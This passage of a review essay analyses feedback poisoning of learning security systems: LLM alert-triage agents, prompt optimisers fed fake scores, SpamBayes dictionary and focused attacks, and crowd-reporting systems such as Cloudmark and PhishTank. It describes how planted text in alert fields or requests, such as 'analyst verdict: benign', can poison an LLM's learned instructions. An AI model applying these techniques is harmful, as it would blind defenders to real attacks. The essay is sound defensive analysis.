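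Recall is the share of threats that the agent escalates. After about 1,000 trial judgements, the system deploys the most accurate skill with a recall of 1.0 on the evolution set. If no skill qualifies, every alert goes to a person. The researchers required perfect recall, rather than subtracting points for missed threats, because a single edit to a skill's text can change recall abruptly.

In one run on alerts about access to stored credentials, the first skill caught all eight threats but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. An edit that exempted programs that met four trust conditions raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but made the skill miss two threats. A later revision classified all five alerts in its own batch correctly but only 22 of the full hundred. No attacker took part, so honest verdicts and ordinary edits caused these swings.

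The researchers then tested the final skills on 150 alerts of each type from a later period. The last column of this table follows from the accuracy figures they report:

| Type of alert | Threats in the evolution set | Threats in the later set | Recall on the later set | Harmless alerts closed in the later set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50 | 66 | 1.0 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 40 | 60 | 0.807 | 76% |
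| Access to stored credentials | 8 | 19 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 98% |

The skill missed about 12 of the 60 threats among suspicious programs, for a recall of 0.807. GEPA and ACE, two general methods for improving a model's instructions, did worse, at 0.49 and 0.58. But the same language model with no skill reached 0.773, so learning raised recall only slightly. The perfect recall in the last row is based on five threats, and a skill that misses one threat in eight would catch all five about half the time. These are the developers' own figures, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the alerts can't leave the enterprise that supplied them. The test also defines a "threat" only as an alert that an analyst escalated.

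Instructions that meet the requirement can still miss many later threats, even when analysts' verdicts are honest. The researchers applied the requirement to the instructions that ACE had produced for suspicious programs. The best qualifying instructions had caught every threat in the evolution set, but they caught only 57.5% of the threats in the later alerts.

Because standards and software change, the system also learns again after deployment. A new round starts when a spot check of closed alerts finds a missed threat or when accuracy falls well below its recent average. Each round replaces the old evolution set with a new one drawn from the latest period. The researchers reason that old verdicts would keep the skill applying outdated standards, since an address that signalled an attack becomes harmless after the firewall blocks it.

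Spot checks catch more missed threats when people re-examine more alerts. If people had re-examined one in twenty closed alerts, they would have had about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 12 missed threats. An attacker who needs just one alert closed would escape such a check 19 times out of 20.

### What one false verdict could do

The recall requirement guards against a skill that dismisses too much. It protects much less against a dishonest analyst, because the system calculates recall from the analysts' verdicts. *REFINE* reports no test with false verdicts, so the calculation below uses its published figures but is not one of its findings.

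In the run on stored credentials, the most accurate skill got 94 of the 100 alerts right but missed one of the eight threats, an unusual program with a valid signature and no identifying information. The requirement ruled this skill out, and the system chose one with 91 correct verdicts and no missed threat. If someone with an analyst's account had marked that alert "dismiss", the set would have contained seven threats, and the rejected skill would have caught all seven. Its accuracy would have risen to 95% and the chosen skill's would have fallen to 90%, so the system would have deployed the skill that closes such alerts.

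The search might have taken a different path with a changed verdict, so the example shows only what is possible. Still, hiding the alert in the login example took 201 false verdicts, even without a cap. A single verdict can have such a large effect here because it removes a threat from the test and relabels it as a harmless alert that the agent should learn to close.

Eight such verdicts would leave the set with no threats. Recall would then be zero divided by zero, and unless the software treats that as a failure, a skill that dismisses everything would qualify with perfect accuracy. The system could not draw replacements from the same period, because it had already used every threat in it. An attacker would probably do better to leave most of the threats in place, since suddenly removing them all might attract attention.

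The attacker needs access to the right alerts. An account that handles a tenth of the queue would receive, on average, fewer than one of the eight threats, but the attacker could affect the others if the account can also change verdicts that colleagues have entered.

The prompt for the model that revises the skill could make a false verdict more harmful. It notes that similar alerts with different verdicts often differ in some other respect, and instructs the model to find that difference and add it to the skill as a condition. This is useful when the analysts had good reasons for their verdicts, but if one verdict is false, the model has to look for a difference that justifies it, and may turn a single false dismissal into a general rule with a plausible explanation.

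As a partial safeguard, the same prompt also requires rules that excuse trusted activity to state when they don't apply. People can also read the final skills, which ran to between 4,100 and 7,600 tokens (words or parts of words) in *REFINE*, so a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing a suspicious rule. ACE's instructions grew to between 18,000 and 58,000 tokens, which few people would check line by line.

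A few false "escalate" verdicts can also have a large effect, in the opposite direction. Since the skill may not miss any threat in the set, one backup job wrongly marked as a threat forces it to escalate every alert it can't distinguish from that job. In the extreme case, only a skill that escalates everything would qualify. It would miss no attacks, but analysts would have to review every alert again.

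Drawing each evolution set afresh limits how long a false verdict lasts, much as forgetting does for a numerical prior. It also drops earlier genuine threats from the set. An attacker could wait for a period when nobody has recorded the kind of attack they plan, then trigger harmless alerts of that kind for analysts to dismiss. The requirement would then offer no protection, even though every verdict was accurate.

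The designers could close much of this gap by also requiring every new skill to catch a trusted set of confirmed attacks. The researchers' objection to using old cases is convincing for an address that the firewall now blocks, but much less convincing for a program that steals passwords.

### Feedback forged inside the data

An attacker may not need an account, because a model that learns by reading receives a case and the feedback on it in the same text, and outsiders often write part of the case. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in prompt optimisers, programs that use a language model to improve a chatbot's instructions from scored examples.

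They took a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and instructed it to be a helpful assistant. An optimiser called TextGrad rewrote this instruction over 50 steps, each time after reading ten requests, the chatbot's answers and a score for their helpfulness. In most of the experiments, all requests came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for dangerous or illegal help. The researchers tested the chatbot on 300 other HarmBench requests and recorded the worst result from any step:

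| What the attacker did | Harmful requests that succeeded at the start | At the worst step |
|---|---|---|
| Sent harmful requests only | 7% | 5% |
| Replaced the score with a measure of harmfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Wrote fake scores into the requests | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with a tenth of the requests from HarmBench | 8% | 18% |
| Fake scores again, against the defence | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone did no damage, because the optimiser reacted to the first batch by telling the chatbot to refuse them. Controlling the score did the most damage, and it also worked on a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rose from 1% to 24%. The fake scores are more worrying because they required no access to the real ones. The attacker ended each request with a line that looked like genuine feedback, giving 10 to requests likely to draw a harmful answer and 0 to the rest. When Zhao and colleagues repeated this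 attack with a score for correctness instead of helpfulness, the worst result reached 56%.

Their defence puts each request between tags to show the optimiser where the request ends and genuine feedback begins. This halved the worst result to 15% without reducing helpfulness, but that is still twice the starting rate. A system that relies on tags should also strip them from outsiders' text, or an attacker could write the closing tag and continue with false feedback.

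Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance. They also studied a chatbot that learned to comply with harmful requests, which is quite different from a triage agent that learns to dismiss attacks. Neither *REFINE* nor Canale gives comparable numbers for a triage agent that receives false feedback.

Alert triage has the same opening, however. An intruder chooses the names of their files, the commands they run and the text of their emails, and all of these can end up in an alert. A file name could contain the words "analyst verdict: benign". In *REFINE*, the model that revises the skill receives the details of each alert and the feedback on it in one entry. *REFINE* leaves alerts crafted by an attacker outside its scope. If this prompt injection worked, the false lesson would stay in the instructions even after the SOC deleted the file.

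### Limits on what the model may decide

Designers can restrict which alerts a model may close, even if they can't limit how much a sentence influences it. In Canale's simulation, models that were free to close any alert removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. The recommended pipeline therefore applies its fixed policy to risk scores of 0.9 or more. Rare and severe signals also bypass the model, which may close any other alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

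Three simulated two-day periods contained 209 attacks, and the detection stage found 127 of them. Of these, 102 (the 80% already mentioned) reached the analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and whether the other 25 did depended on that verdict. Google's Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The small fine-tuned model lost 15 of the 25 after one pass of training and none after two.

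The figures also imply a worst case that Canale does not state. If false verdicts had taught the model to close everything it was allowed to close, it could have hidden at most those 25 attacks, and the share of all attacks found would have fallen from 61% to 49%. This limit works like a cap on decisions, and it holds even if nobody knows what the model has learned. The confidence condition adds no further protection, since a poisoned model can learn to report a confidence of 0.9 as easily as the fine-tuned one did.

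Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but each of the 25 attacks still had at least one other alert, because the pipeline raises alerts on all the accounts and machines that an attack touches. Canale also ran an automated attacker that wrote innocent explanations into fields such as file names and command lines, saw the verdict and tried again, for up to four rounds. The attacker got the model to close the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but both attacks had another alert that it could not alter.

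The results were weaker on three fresh periods that Canale generated after finalizing the design. The pipeline found 57% of the attacks, and Gemini 4 missed four that the detection stage had caught. The more serious weakness is in the detection stage, which caught 17% of attacks of types held back from tuning, against 88% of those of types used in it. Limiting the model's decisions can't help with attacks missed at that stage. The simulated company, with 200 employees, faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would, so the counts are better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

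The pipeline also updates its rules by collecting exceptions for harmless activity during its warm-up, the first twelve hours of each period. An intruder who is already inside could use harmless activity in those hours to trigger the same rules that a later theft would trigger, and so get an exception in advance. Canale's main results don't include an attacker who does this, and the scores exclude attacks that begin during the warm-up.

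Such an exception could do more damage than a poisoned model, because it takes effect before the system calculates the risk score. If the system suppresses an attack's signals, the attack's score may never reach 0.9, and the attack may never become an alert. The worst case of 25 lost attacks therefore assumes that the exceptions are sound. To guard against bad exceptions, a SOC could require a second person to approve each new one, or exclude the rules for its most serious alerts from this kind of learning.

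## SpamBayes: poisoning a filter through correctly labelled mail

The best-known early experiment in feedback poisoning was an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from mail that people have sorted into spam and legitimate messages. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained it to block legitimate mail, using only correctly labelled messages.

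A spammer might want the filter to misclassify so much legitimate mail that the victim switches it off and sees the advertisements again. A company bidding for a contract might want the filter to hide its competitors' bids.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0, for legitimate mail, and 1, for spam. It first calculates the observed spam rate P, which corrects for any difference between the amounts of spam and legitimate mail:

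P = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

It then combines P with a starting belief x about words it has never met:

f = (s·x + N·P)/(s + N)

N is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the strength of the starting belief. This is the same kind of estimate as the learned prior for an alert, with s as the pseudo-count.

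Suppose that a user has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. A supplier's name appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, the name scores 0.5/11, or 0.05, which counts strongly in favour of any message that contains it. An attacker now sends 100 spam messages with the name in them, and the user labels them as spam. P rises from 0 to 0.91 and the name scores 0.90. A stronger starting belief makes both numbers less extreme:

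| | s = 1 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Score after 100 attack messages | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Attack messages that push the score above 0.6 | 16 | 41 |
| Legitimate messages that bring a new word below 0.4 | 1 | 26 |

The last two rows matter because SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. At s = 100 the attacker has to send about two and a half times as many messages, but the filter also needs 26 legitimate messages containing a new word, instead of one, before it uses the word. The stronger prior therefore slows learning from legitimate mail more than it slows the attack. It also doesn't limit how far an attacker can raise a word's score, since 1,000 attack messages would bring the name to 0.94 even at s = 100.

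An attack raises a word's score much less if the word has already appeared in many legitimate messages. If the name had appeared in 1,000 of the 5,000 legitimate messages, 100 attack messages would raise its score only to 0.09, even at s = 1.

To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of the words with the most extreme scores and combines them with a statistical test called Fisher's method. It runs the test once on the scores f and once on 1 − f:

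H = 1 − χ²(−2 × sum of ln f)

S = 1 − χ²(−2 × sum of ln(1 − f))

message score = (1 + H − S)/2

For n words, χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. H approaches 0 when many words point to legitimate mail, and S approaches 0 when many point to spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate at a score of 0.15 or less, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

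An attacker can hide a message without knowing every word in it. For example, a message with ten informative words that each score 0.05 has an overall score of practically 0. If the attacker has raised five of those words to 0.90, the message scores 0.40 and the filter marks it as unsure. If the attacker has raised eight, the message scores 0.92 and goes to the spam folder.

### Why the labels are true

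Nelson and colleagues restricted the attacker in two ways. The attacker writes the body of each message but not its headers, the lines that record its sender and route. The filter also always learns the attack messages as spam. That label is correct, so the attack doesn't depend on anyone mislabelling mail, whether by mistake or on purpose.

In the file-copying example, an intruder arranged harmless activity so that analysts would honestly dismiss it. The spammer also relies on honest verdicts, but sends messages that users will correctly mark as spam. SpamBayes applies each verdict to every word in the message, although the user judged only the message as a whole. Giving more weight to accurate users would not help, because the verdicts are already correct.

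The idea had already appeared in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for June 2004* (2004), in a post that Boing Boing (2004) attributed to the computer scientist Ed Felten. The post was about the meaningless strings of innocent words that spammers were adding to their messages. A large spammer could put one chosen word into all of its strings, and users would teach their own filters to treat that word as a sign of spam. Felten expected this to fail for words that were already frequent in a user's legitimate mail, and the calculation above confirms this. But it might work for a word that was about to become common, such as the name of a politician or the title of a new film.

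The attack mail has to enter the training data, which is easy if an organisation retrains its filter every week on everything it receives, as Nelson and colleagues assumed. Some people train their filters only on mistakes. In that case, the attack message must get past the filter before the user has a mistake to correct.

### The dictionary attack

A spammer who knows nothing about the victim's mail can include every word the victim might use. Nelson and colleagues tried this with the 98,568 words in the Aspell English spelling dictionary. They also used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because these included slang and common misspellings. A third, idealised version contained every possible word. No real attacker could send it, but it shows the worst case.

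The researchers drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 that combined emails from the company Enron with added spam. They trained the filter on nine tenths of the sample and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every message had been used for testing. They varied the share of attack messages in the training mail from 0.1% to 10%. At 1%, or 101 attack messages, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Barreno (2008) found in his thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, that neither the size of the training set nor its share of spam made much difference.

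Two years later, four of the researchers published more detailed figures. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, used smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, so that 1% meant only about ten attack messages:

| Attack at 1% of training mail | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
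| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 53% of legitimate mail here, compared with 36% in 2008, perhaps partly because the inboxes were smaller. In both experiments the filter became nearly useless, because people rarely look in their spam folders and a large "unsure" folder saves them no time.

The attack also raised the share of spam that the filter labelled correctly from 80% to between 98% and 100%. Almost none of the spammer's advertisements therefore get through until the victim gives up on the filter, so the attack is more useful to someone who wants to do harm than to someone who wants to sell things.

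The attack is also much larger than 1% when measured in words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, the attacker would therefore have supplied about three quarters of the words in the training set. Justin Mason, who had worked on an earlier poisoning experiment, raised this when he sent the paper to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested limiting the number of words that the filter learns from each message (Mason, 2008, *interesting paper*). With a limit of 500, for example, an attacker would need 180 messages instead of one to cover 90,000 words once. Such a cap would do little against an attacker who needs only a few words.

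### The focused attack

Someone who wants to block a particular message can send a much shorter spam email containing the words they expect that message to use. A contractor trying to block competing bids might include the names of rival firms, their products and their employees. Bids often follow a common template, which makes their wording easier to guess.

To simulate this, Nelson and colleagues picked a legitimate message as the target and let the attacker guess each of its words correctly with a fixed probability. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, an attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets. A partial guess was often enough because the scores of words in the attack rose much more than the scores of the target's other words fell.

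The size of the effect varied a good deal between experiments. With half the words guessed and 100 attack messages, the original paper reported that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Barreno repeated the experiment for his thesis and got nearly 100%. He had taken care that the technical headers of each attack message matched its new body, which may explain the difference, because SpamBayes could have misread the words in a message whose headers described some other format. The 2010 figures, for about ten attack messages in an inbox of 1,000, are closer to the thesis:

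| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

This is targeted poisoning. The victim may never discover it, because a purchasing manager who receives one fewer bid than expected has little reason to suspect the filter.

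### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate quiz set from mail whose labels are already known.
2. Train one filter on the training set alone, and a second on the same set plus the new message.
3. Let both filters label the quiz set, and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
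4. Repeat this with other random sets and average the results.
5. Discard the new message if the average damage is too great.

The damage shows only when the training set is small. In the large inbox from the earlier example, one attack message raises the score of the supplier's name only from 0.05 to 0.12. In a training set of twenty messages, one attack message raises the score of a word the filter has never seen from 0.5 to 0.75, and a dictionary attack does this to thousands of words at once.

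The first test used training sets of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50, about half of them legitimate. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate quiz messages that the filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these values would have rejected all the attack messages and kept all the others.

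The 2010 experiment used larger sets, of 100 messages each, and a more careful cut-off. Barreno and colleagues measured the effect of 50 ordinary messages and rejected a new message if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median effect of those 50. RONI again stopped every dictionary message, but this time it also discarded 2.8% of harmless legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam.

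When there was no attack, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled correctly from 97% to 95%. The share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took roughly a hundred times as long with RONI, although Barreno and colleagues had not tried to optimise it. They also worried that RONI might reject a new kind of spam because it looks more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam, in which case the defence would discard the corrections most useful to the filter.

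Against the focused attack, RONI mostly failed. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The table compares how often the target still got through:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled legitimate without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
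| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The quiz is made up of old mail, but the attack harms one future message that may resemble none of it. An attacker who knows every word of that message probably sends much the same text each time, so RONI tends to reject either all of the attack messages or none. That would explain why about a fifth of the targets got through and most of the others did not.

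An organisation that knows which mail it most needs to receive could add examples, such as last year's bids, to the quiz. This should help when new bids follow the old template, but it would not protect an unexpected message. The quiz must also contain only trusted mail. If the pool used for the quiz and training sets already contains the attacker's mail, the filter may have learned so much from it that one more attack message makes no visible difference.

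### Moving the thresholds

The second defence, the dynamic threshold, leaves the poisoned mail in the training data and replaces the fixed cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9 with values taken from the data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. If the legitimate messages still score lower than the spam, new cut-offs could separate them again.

The program splits the training mail in half, trains a filter on one half and uses it to score the other. For each possible cut-off t, it then calculates

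g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

With a single cut-off at t, the mistakes would be legitimate messages above t and spam below it, and g is the share of those mistakes that are missed spam. g is near 0 when t is very low, because almost all the mistakes are then legitimate messages, and near 1 when t is very high. The program sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which leave a narrower range for "unsure".

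In tests with dictionary attacks, the filter with the defence no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up 1% of the inbox. The paper's conclusion describes the defence as a success, which seems generous, because a user who has to sort nearly all the spam by hand has lost most of the benefit of a filter, as the spammer intended.

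This defence is unlikely to stop a focused attack. New thresholds help when all scores rise together, but a focused attack raises the score of one message above those of other legitimate mail. A threshold high enough to let that message through would also let through any spam with a lower score.

### Did spammers actually do this?

By 2006, companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether anyone could poison Bayesian filters, the word-counting family that includes SpamBayes. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that their answers tended to follow their commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little or no effect. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, since he came from the project behind POPFile, another Bayesian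 filter.

Part of the disagreement came from treating two attacks as one. Spammers can add innocent words to get a message past the filter, which is evasion, or to make those words look suspicious once users have labelled the message, which is poisoning. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had made Bayesian filters popular, argued that evasion required words typical of each recipient's own mail, and that spammers couldn't know them. The SpamBayes developer Tim Peters made the same point in *spam classification breaker* (Peters, 2004), writing that a spammer without access to a user's training data would have to deduce those words. This is a good argument against evasion, but it does not rule out a dictionary attack, which uses so many words that the right ones are among them.

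The SpamBayes developers had already questioned a paper about evading their filter. Wittel and Wu (2004) reported in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that about fifty common English words were enough to get a message past SpamBayes. In the mailing-list thread *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Montanaro (2004) found this puzzling, because common words should score between 0.4 and 0.6, a range the filter ignores. Pitt (2004) objected that the test message had almost no headers and that a public collection of mail was unlike anyone's real inbox.

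Meyer (2004) then reran the experiment with 1,000 versions of the message, each padded with 200 common words. A filter trained on public mail labelled 986 of them legitimate. A filter trained on Meyer's own mail labelled 387 spam, 613 unsure and none legitimate. With two other training methods, it kept more than 800 in the spam folder. These results support Pitt's second objection. They are also a reason for caution about the Berkeley figures, which came from a public collection too.

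Pitt also expected that once enough spam contained common words, continued training would make those words neutral or even "spammy". He meant this as reassurance that the filter would adapt. Four years later, Nelson and colleagues used the same adaptation as their attack.

By 2006 there was some experimental evidence that poisoning could work. Graham-Cumming described a test at Dalhousie University in which researchers added common words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of messages flagged as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. He also tried his own attack, designed to let spam through. He sent a filter spam messages that each contained one meaningless word, so that every genuine spam word became a smaller part of the total. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical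 or defeatable".

Five months later he helped to find an attack that took much less effort. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited the way POPFile counted every repetition of a word. They sent three spam messages, each with "thanks", "next" and "end" repeated 1,000 times. POPFile first classified the messages as legitimate, because the repeated words were slightly more common in legitimate mail. The user then corrected each mistake, as POPFile encouraged users to do, which added 1,000 to the spam count of each word. After three accurate corrections, POPFile classified a friendly note containing the words as spam with a probability of 0.9998.

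The evasion led to the corrections that poisoned the filter, so this attack works even on people who train the filter only on its mistakes. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested capping how many times a word counts in one message. SpamBayes already did this in effect, because it counts the messages that contain a word and ignores repetitions within a message.

There is little evidence from real inboxes. Hartley (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, complained that spammers had been padding messages with stories and lists of innocent words since February of that year, and that as a result more than half of his spam was rated no higher than "suspect". Montanaro replied that he got plenty of spam without having that problem, and wondered whether Hartley's training data contained mistakes. Neither message shows that a spammer meant to poison a filter. Mason, who had worked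 on the Dalhousie test, wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since, but he still thought RONI might be worth adding.

Mason's observation is some evidence about dictionary attacks, because they would be hard to miss. According to Guillion and Graham-Cumming's figures, 10,000 short words take up about 58 kilobytes, so a 90,000-word message would exceed half a megabyte. The observation is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, which use short messages and have a single victim who may never learn of the missing mail.

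Mail filtering has also changed since 2008. Most people now use a large provider's filter, which considers the sender's identity and reputation as well as the words. Even then, the popular filter SpamAssassin used a word learner as only one of several components, and Barreno thought the attacks might have little overall effect on it. The percentages from the SpamBayes experiments therefore do not apply to mailboxes today. A provider that learns from all its users has far more legitimate mail to outweigh an attacker's words, but it also accepts spam reports from anyone who opens an account.

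## Spam reports, phishing votes and shared virus labels

A spammer who opens accounts with a mail provider can send spam to them and mark it as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups try this on Gmail with massive numbers of reports. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google recorded at least four large attempts to shift the boundary Gmail's classifier had learned between spam and legitimate mail.

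Bursztein helped defend Gmail, so his account is first-hand evidence that attackers feed false corrections to a working system. He doesn't say how many reports or accounts were involved, or whether any of the attempts let more spam through. Google could also count only the attempts it noticed, and a few careful reports a day would be much harder to notice than a flood.

He recommends three defences. The first is to prevent any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, either by limiting reports per user or by giving each further report less weight. The second is to run a newly trained classifier alongside the old one on the same mail and compare their results. The third is a "golden dataset", a trusted set that a new classifier must label correctly before release. He also notes that limits per account encourage attackers to create more accounts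 or buy them on black-market forums, which routinely sell them.

Google also saw false feedback against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store rankings. Bursztein advises designers never to let feedback trigger a penalty directly. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from fake praise, because attackers sometimes buy it for innocent people to get them penalised.

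### Making influence slow to earn

Even when accounts are easy to create, a provider can make influence hard to gain. *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (Prakash and O'Donnell, 2005) describes how the anti-spam company Cloudmark built its filter on this idea. When a user reports a message, software on the user's computer reduces it to fingerprints of 14 to 20 bytes, designed so that slightly altered copies share a fingerprint. The company blocks a fingerprint for everybody only after several trusted users have reported it.

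Cloudmark's undated white paper *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* explains how users become trusted. Cloudmark began with only a few hand-picked, highly trusted reporters, and everyone who joined later started with zero trust. When trusted users confirm that a message is spam, the system gives a small reward to one of the first people to report it. People who disagree with the trusted majority lose trust, and the penalties are larger than the rewards.

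The system uses reporters' trust to calculate its confidence that a fingerprint belongs to spam. Cloudmark's formula is more complicated, but suppose that confidence is the total trust of those who report "spam" minus the total trust of those who report "not spam", and that the system blocks messages when confidence reaches 10. Three reporters with a trust of 4 each bring the confidence to 12, so the system blocks the message. If another reporter with a trust of 4 marks it as legitimate, confidence drops to 8 and the message gets through again. Reports from a thousand new accounts would not change the confidence, because each new account has a trust of zero.

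According to Cloudmark, attackers most commonly try to unblock a mailing before they send it to the general public. They must first earn trust by correctly reporting other people's spam for a long time, and the majority's penalties soon take that trust away. The company concludes that one or a few trusted identities can do only negligible damage.

That conclusion seems too strong. Spammers know before anybody else which messages are spam, because they send them. They could send throwaway campaigns, report them first from their own accounts and collect some of the rewards for early reports, while losing a few mailings to blocking. The penalties also depend on other trusted users seeing the message and disagreeing. A fraudulent email sent to thirty employees of one company may never reach enough trusted users.

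An attacker may not need to win the vote to get spam past the filter. Cloudmark noticed early on that trusted users disagreed about some newsletters, so their fingerprints kept crossing the threshold. It set the system to label such cases "contested" and leave them to other filters. A few trusted accounts that create disagreement about a spam message might therefore be enough to stop this filter from blocking it. How many it would take depends on details that Cloudmark has not described. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (2008) also noted that few details of such systems were available. The white paper reports no attack figures either, so it is better evidence of how the defence works than of how effective it is.

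### PhishTank's few busy voters

PhishTank, a public service that collects reports of phishing websites, published much more about its voters. A phishing site imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords. Anyone could register with PhishTank, submit a suspicious web address and vote on other people's submissions. *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) analysed 881,511 votes on submissions from February to September 2007.

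A group of 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. They averaged about 26,000 each, while the other 3,773 participants averaged about 60. Even these averages hide large differences, because the number of votes per person followed a power law. Among people who voted at least 30 times, the share who cast more than x votes was roughly

(x/30)^−0.646

so about one in twenty of them cast more than 3,000. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found similarly skewed participation in Web of Trust, a service whose users rate websites.

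The most active participants also made the fewest mistakes. Other users voted down 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. PhishTank did not reveal how each person voted, so Moore and Clayton could measure only how often voters took part in disputed decisions. Votes on disputed decisions made up 14% of the votes by people who cast fewer than 100, and 3.7% of those by the most active voters.

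PhishTank's final decisions were mostly right. Moore and Clayton found 42 decisions that it later reversed, 39 of which had wrongly labelled a site as phishing. Thirty of those sites belonged to legitimate banks, and voters had also labelled eBay's main address as phishing. Twelve of the 42 wrong decisions had been unanimous. The true number of errors could be higher, since the researchers could count only mistakes that somebody had disputed.

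Some of these errors were not independent. There were 161 users who cast most of their votes in disputed decisions, and they voted on the same submissions nearly ninety times as often as expected by chance. They could have been working together or even have been one person, but Moore and Clayton think it more likely that honest people made the same mistakes.

An attacker could exploit the system in several ways. A phisher might vote to clear only their own sites, while someone who wanted to discredit PhishTank could submit legitimate sites and vote to condemn them. On average only five votes were cast for each submission, so a handful of false ones could matter. Moore and Clayton show why the obvious defences work badly:

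- A limit on votes per person would silence the people who do most of the work. With a limit of 100, the moderators' 652,625 votes would shrink to 2,500 at most. Attackers could avoid the limit by registering more identities, using the many hijacked computers they already control.
- A minimum number of correct votes is easy to reach, because 97% of submissions really were phishing sites. Someone who votes "phish" every time soon builds a good record, just as an analyst can by dismissing every alert.
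- A ban after a fixed number of mistakes would hit the most productive people first. The user with the most submissions also had the most invalid ones, 578.
- A ban on anyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would exclude 44% of all submitters, while an attacker could stay under the limit by adding easy correct votes.

The "rock-phish" gang made those easy votes especially plentiful by giving each victim a slightly different web address, so its 3,260 domains accounted for 60% of all submissions. The addresses had a recognisable format, so a simple program could have voted on them correctly thousands of times. Its operator would have built up an excellent voting record without helping PhishTank or harming any phisher whose domains PhishTank had already listed.

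PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton that they weighted votes by past accuracy. Moore and Clayton suggested relying only on the moderators during a suspected attack. This would keep out an attacker's fake accounts, but it would also make each moderator's account more valuable to a thief. A stolen moderator account comes with a long, accurate record and can cast thousands of votes without looking unusual. Moore and Clayton doubted that phishers were organised enough to bribe moderators, and they reported no vote-rigging.

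Waiting for several people to agree also takes time. In a four-week comparison with a company whose own staff checked reports, PhishTank received ordinary phishing addresses about 11 minutes earlier on average but confirmed them 16 hours later.

### A false label that spread between antivirus companies

Antivirus companies also learn from each other's verdicts. Many receive files through VirusTotal, a website that scans each uploaded file with dozens of antivirus programs, or "engines", and shows all their verdicts. A company can treat a competitor's verdict as a clue and then examine the file, or copy the verdict without examining the file.

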